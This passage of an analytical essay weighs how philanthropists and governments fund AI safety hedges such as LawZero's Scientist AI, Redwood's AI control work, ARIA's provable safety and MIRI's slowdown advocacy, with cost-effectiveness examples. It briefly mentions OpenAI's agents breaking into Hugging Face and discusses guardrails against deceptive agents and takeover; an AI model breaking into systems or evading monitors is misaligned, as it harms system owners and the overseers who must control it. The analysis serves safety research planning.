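| Scientist AI | Up to C$300 million for LawZero (September 2026) | 1–10 | Canada and Germany | Training at frontier scale, no published price |

The staff estimates are rough. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and left out policy work and most efforts to slow AI down. They estimated that between one and ten people work on Scientist AI, although LawZero already had 15 staff when it launched, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). The "iterative alignment" row covers only work that adjusts models through their outputs, so it leaves out interpretability and most testing.

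LawZero's finances have changed the most. It started in June 2025 with about $30 million, which Bengio expected to last 18 months, and LawZero (2025) reported a total of more than $35 million that August. The new government money is roughly six times that total. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. The governments promised "up to" this amount, so some may never arrive. The figure excludes the computing resources that Nvidia donated, which LawZero (2026) announced in July. LawZero (2026) plans to spend the government money on more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing facility in Canada.

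The £59 million for provable safety covers the whole programme that Dalrymple designed at ARIA, including the £18 million that ARIA moved from machine learning to tools. It excludes money from philanthropists and what companies spend on formal verification for commercial reasons.

For AI control, the largest published sum comes from Coefficient Giving, one of the biggest philanthropic funders of AI safety. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Redwood Research had been running on a $36 million grant. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its staff had recommended more than $70 million over the next two years. Neither figure includes what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend on monitoring their own agents, which could easily be more.

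Among the groups campaigning for a slowdown, only MIRI has its full accounts included here. MIRI's *Financial Statements* record $3.8 million for outreach and $1.8 million for research in 2025, with most of the rest going to management. In 2024 they record $3.2 million for research and $1.8 million for outreach. Technical alignment work probably gets less than the research figure, because *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* counts most of the organisation's policy work as research. Each year, Redwood will have more than four times MIRI's expected budget for 2026. MIRI's figures exclude other groups' campaigns, such as Irreplaceable's seven-figure campaign.

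Agent foundations is the hardest hedge to price, because its researchers work alone or in very small groups. At the end of 2025, MIRI held $192,911 for the Eisenstat Research Program, presumably the work of Sam Eisenstat, who developed the theory of condensation. That might pay one researcher for about a year.

The UK's Alignment Project supports several lines of work. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports a total of £27 million as of February 2026, and 60 grants chosen from more than 800 applications. One grant went to LawZero. The others range across mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and many aim to improve the empirical methods, so not all of the £27 million funds hedges.

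### What the next dollar buys

The Alignment Project's 60 grants average at most £450,000 each, or less if some of the money is for later rounds. Reviewers shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so extra money would go to the best of the remaining 41 rather than to more projects like the average one funded. Funding all 41 at £450,000 each would cost about £18 million. Any money beyond that would have to go to some of the 700 or so applications that were not shortlisted. The acceptance rate of below 8% is therefore weaker evidence of a funding shortage than it looks.

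The scarce resource is often people. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The number of experienced researchers has probably not grown sixfold in two years. Coefficient Giving thinks that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. It now advertises for founders through *Project Tailwind*.

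When researchers are scarce, a grant can just move them from one approach to another. If a control team uses $10 million to hire ten researchers away from interpretability, the empirical methods lose the people the hedge gains. Money does more when it brings in people who would otherwise have worked outside AI safety. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Agent foundations and provable safety could both benefit from such people, provided they choose problems for their importance to safety rather than their elegance.

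A slowdown campaign may lack money more than people. MIRI tried to raise $6 million by the end of 2025, and said it did not know whether it could hire one or two new communications staff or many more. Its accounts show only $2.3 million in contributions and grants for the whole year, although some pledges may have arrived later. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a new anonymous donor who has given at least $500,000 in 2026, but this would not close the gap.

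Bengio wants Scientist AI to guard other companies' agents, and thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he describes LawZero's early work as a demonstration meant to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models, but he does not name a price. Less funding than that would pay for research and perhaps a guardrail for weaker agents, but not protection from the strongest ones.

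Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full-scale Scientist AI would raise *q* by 8 percentage points and a smaller one would add nothing. An extra $10 million with a 5% chance of deciding whether the project reached full scale would then raise *q* by an expected 0.4 points. With a 1% chance, the expected gain would be only 0.08 points. The project's total cost matters less to a donor than how close other donors have brought it to full scale. Early donations may have been especially effective, since $35 million of private money came before a government commitment six times as large, but nobody can say how much of that commitment they caused.

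Extra money also achieves little where AI companies would do the work anyway, and ARIA judged that this was true of its machine-learning grant. This is the main doubt about funding AI control, but it applies less to Redwood's grant because an outside group can do work that a company would not do for itself, such as investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Finally, the value of a grant depends on when it arrives. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Stan reports, but few people can give that money away yet. The pledges of Anthropic's founders were worth $112 billion at the price of the company's public offering in November, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until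 spring 2027.

If that money comes, each dollar will probably do less good. In Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, Berger expects the cost of saving a child's life to rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more as donors use up the cheapest opportunities. Something similar could happen to AI safety. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, reasoned that a donor's dollars are worth more now if a lot of money will reach their favourite charities next year. Coefficient Giving agrees, but its reason is that organisations need time to hire and plan, so those that expand now will be able to use the later money well.

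### The case for backing long shots

Most of these hedges will probably fail. Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested tool AI in 2012, argued in the 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving* that a high chance of failure need not deter a funder. A venture capitalist can lose money on most investments and still do well because a few succeed enormously. Karnofsky, writing for the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), thought philanthropy might work the same way and was willing to support projects with a more than 90% chance of failure. The essay's examples of successful philanthropy include the private money behind the contraceptive pill and the crop research that led to the Green Revolution.

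The argument applies particularly well to agent foundations. Suppose a $10 million programme has a 99% chance of achieving nothing and a 1% chance of producing a theory that raises *q* by 40 points. Its expected gain is 0.4 points, the same as that of a project certain to add 0.4, but a funder who insisted on evidence of steady progress would never fund it.

The main weakness is that the same argument can excuse any long shot. Someone can always claim a 1% chance of an enormous benefit, and failure does not refute the claim, because everyone expected the bet to fail. If a funder makes ten such bets, all ten will fail 90% of the time if each has a 1% chance of success, and 99% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance. After ten failures, the funder still has almost no idea which figure was right, though the bets are worth only a tenth as much if it was 0.1%.

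Unlike a venture capital investment, a hedge against AI takeover may never get a final test that its funders can learn from. They therefore need intermediate tests that the research could fail. For example, LawZero could find that its new training does not make small models more honest, which would be a good reason to give it less money. Agent foundations is harder to judge this way because it makes few claims that can be tested yet. A funder could still check whether each new theorem needs weaker assumptions than the last, as Demski's later results on tiling do.

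Karnofsky's safeguards were to favour important, neglected problems and to understand a field thoroughly before funding it. These help a funder choose between long shots, but they do not show whether a 1% estimate should have been 0.1%.

### Two funders with the same facts

Suppose that two funders, Vera and Hugo, each have $10 million and are choosing between a slowdown campaign and a non-agentic design such as Scientist AI. All the numbers are illustrative. They agree that the money would raise the chance that each hedge works by this many percentage points:

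| Use of $10 million | If failure is visible | If failure is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Non-agentic design | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The slowdown does much better after a visible failure because politicians usually act in response to events. The design does equally well whether or not the failure is visible because its safety argument does not depend on anyone noticing a problem.

Vera thinks that 70% of failures would be visible, so for her the slowdown is worth 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 points. Hugo thinks that only 20% would be visible, so for him it is worth 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 points. The design is worth 0.40 points to both, so Vera should fund the slowdown and Hugo should fund the design. The two hedges are worth the same when a third of failures are visible, so either person should switch if their estimate crosses that point.

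These values apply only if the empirical methods fail. If the chance of failure is 30%, Vera's grant adds about 0.22 points to the overall chance of success and Hugo's adds 0.12.

Neither choice is very secure. Vera's would change if she had overestimated the slowdown's effect by a factor of more than about 1.8, and Hugo's if he had overestimated the design's by more than about 1.4. Errors of that size are entirely possible. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the slowdown's value first in each pair:

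| Assumption | Vera: slowdown, design | Hugo: slowdown, design |
|---|---|---|
| As above | **0.73**, 0.40 | 0.28, **0.40** |
| Other funders would have paid for half of the design work | **0.73**, 0.20 | **0.28**, 0.20 |
| A slowdown adopted for other reasons also helps in hidden failures, which raises its effect there from 0.1 to 0.3 points | **0.79**, 0.40 | **0.44**, 0.40 |
| The campaign has a one in four chance of doing as much harm in visible failures as it would otherwise do good | 0.38, **0.40** | 0.18, **0.40** |
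| Early tests succeed, and the design's effect doubles | 0.73, **0.80** | 0.28, **0.80** |

Hugo should worry most about the first change. An extra $10 million would add only about 5% to what Canada and Germany have already promised LawZero, and the two governments might have paid for the same work anyway. The same sum would more than double MIRI's yearly budget. MIRI might not be able to spend it well, and the last million would probably achieve less than the first, but Hugo's money would be much less likely to simply replace someone else's.

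The second change is plausible if voters' worries about jobs, hacking or electricity lead to a cap that also happens to stop a misaligned model. For Hugo, the effect in hidden failures only has to exceed 0.25 points for the slowdown to win.

Vera's ranking depends on how likely campaigning is to backfire. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety advocacy for the research group Rethink Priorities, thinks this risk is smaller than many people believe. In his research on protests, he found that peaceful ones increased public support, and he expects milder forms of advocacy to be at least as safe, though he has no direct evidence for that. He also says that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and that he does not understand why. A one in four chance of equal harm is enough to change Vera's ranking, so their reasons are worth finding out.

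Timing could also change the ranking. If Hugo thought dangerous AI had a 50% chance of arriving before LawZero had a usable system, the design's value would fall to 0.20 and he should switch to the slowdown, unless a new law was equally likely to come too late.

A funder with much more money can fund more than one hedge. Suppose a second $10 million for the design would add half as much as the first. It would be worth 0.20 points to Hugo, less than the 0.28 he could get from the slowdown, so with $20 million he should fund both. A large foundation can therefore spread its grants widely even if all its staff share one view of how alignment will fail.

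### How funders have divided their money

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving will lead what the foundation calls rigorous alignment research. Arb lists Irving's earlier work at UK AISI under both debate and mathematical guarantees for training methods, so the grant may be partly a hedge and partly an attempt to improve the main methods. Coefficient Giving is Redwood's largest funder, but its grant to Redwood is less than half as large. Redwood had argued that investment in control should be at least similar to investment in alignment, and these two grants fall short of that.

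The foundation's stated reasons are mostly about timing. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it wants organisations to be ready for new donors. One of its teams plans for short timelines, while others hedge across different timelines. This mix protects against being wrong about when AI becomes dangerous, which is different from protecting against the failure of training and interpretability.

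Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of this work, have another reason to fund policy work before a visible failure. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna compares AI to nuclear energy, where early accidents led to rules so strict that they stalled the American industry for decades. She suggests that more thoughtful regulation beforehand might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. She also thinks competition pushes companies to move too fast, and that managing the risks therefore requires coordination between companies and between countries. Her argument supports moderate rules rather than a halt.

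Governments give quite different reasons. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented the LawZero funding as a way to strengthen the country's control over its own AI, and its industry minister, Mélanie Joly, spoke of good jobs. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, mentioned technological sovereignty but also called Scientist AI an alternative to agents that might prove uncontrollable. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the dedicated Canadian computing facility as central to the plan. Money given for these reasons would probably not have gone to tiling theorems or a campaign for a treaty, so the other hedges have lost little funding to LawZero. The governments might also lose interest if LawZero produced good safety research but no Canadian or German AI industry.

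OpenAI comes closest to giving the reason for a hedge. When it contributed $7.5 million to the UK's Alignment Project in February 2026, it said some of the money should go to work that would still be valuable if today's leading methods stop working on larger models (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). OpenAI left the choice of projects to UK AISI. The sum is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving recommended for Redwood and about what MIRI spends in a year.

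Dickens thinks funders give too little to advocacy relative to research. By his rough estimate, getting safety proposals into law receives less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cites a count based on LinkedIn profiles that found three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He argues that AI companies fund a lot of technical research but mostly lobby against safety regulation, so philanthropists are almost the only source of money for advocacy in favor of it. He expected Congress to become friendlier to regulation after the 2026 elections, and the large Democratic gains in November make that more likely.

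His argument that advocacy is neglected is strong. He is less convincing on whether it beats every technical hedge, because he has no background in policy, spent three months on the whole review, and chose advocacy partly for lack of the expertise to judge technical projects. Neglect raises Δ*q* only if more campaigning has a real chance of changing what governments do.

Much of the philanthropic money also depends on the share prices of AI companies. Stan points out that this is increasingly true of funding for independent scrutiny of those companies, since the expected new donors hold their wealth in Anthropic and OpenAI. Tuna and Moskovitz have moved their Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle. A visible failure of alignment could make AI shares collapse, so donors might have the least to give when politicians were most willing to act. A strict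 slowdown could reduce the money for every other hedge in the same way. ARIA, UK AISI and LawZero are less exposed because governments provide much of their funding.
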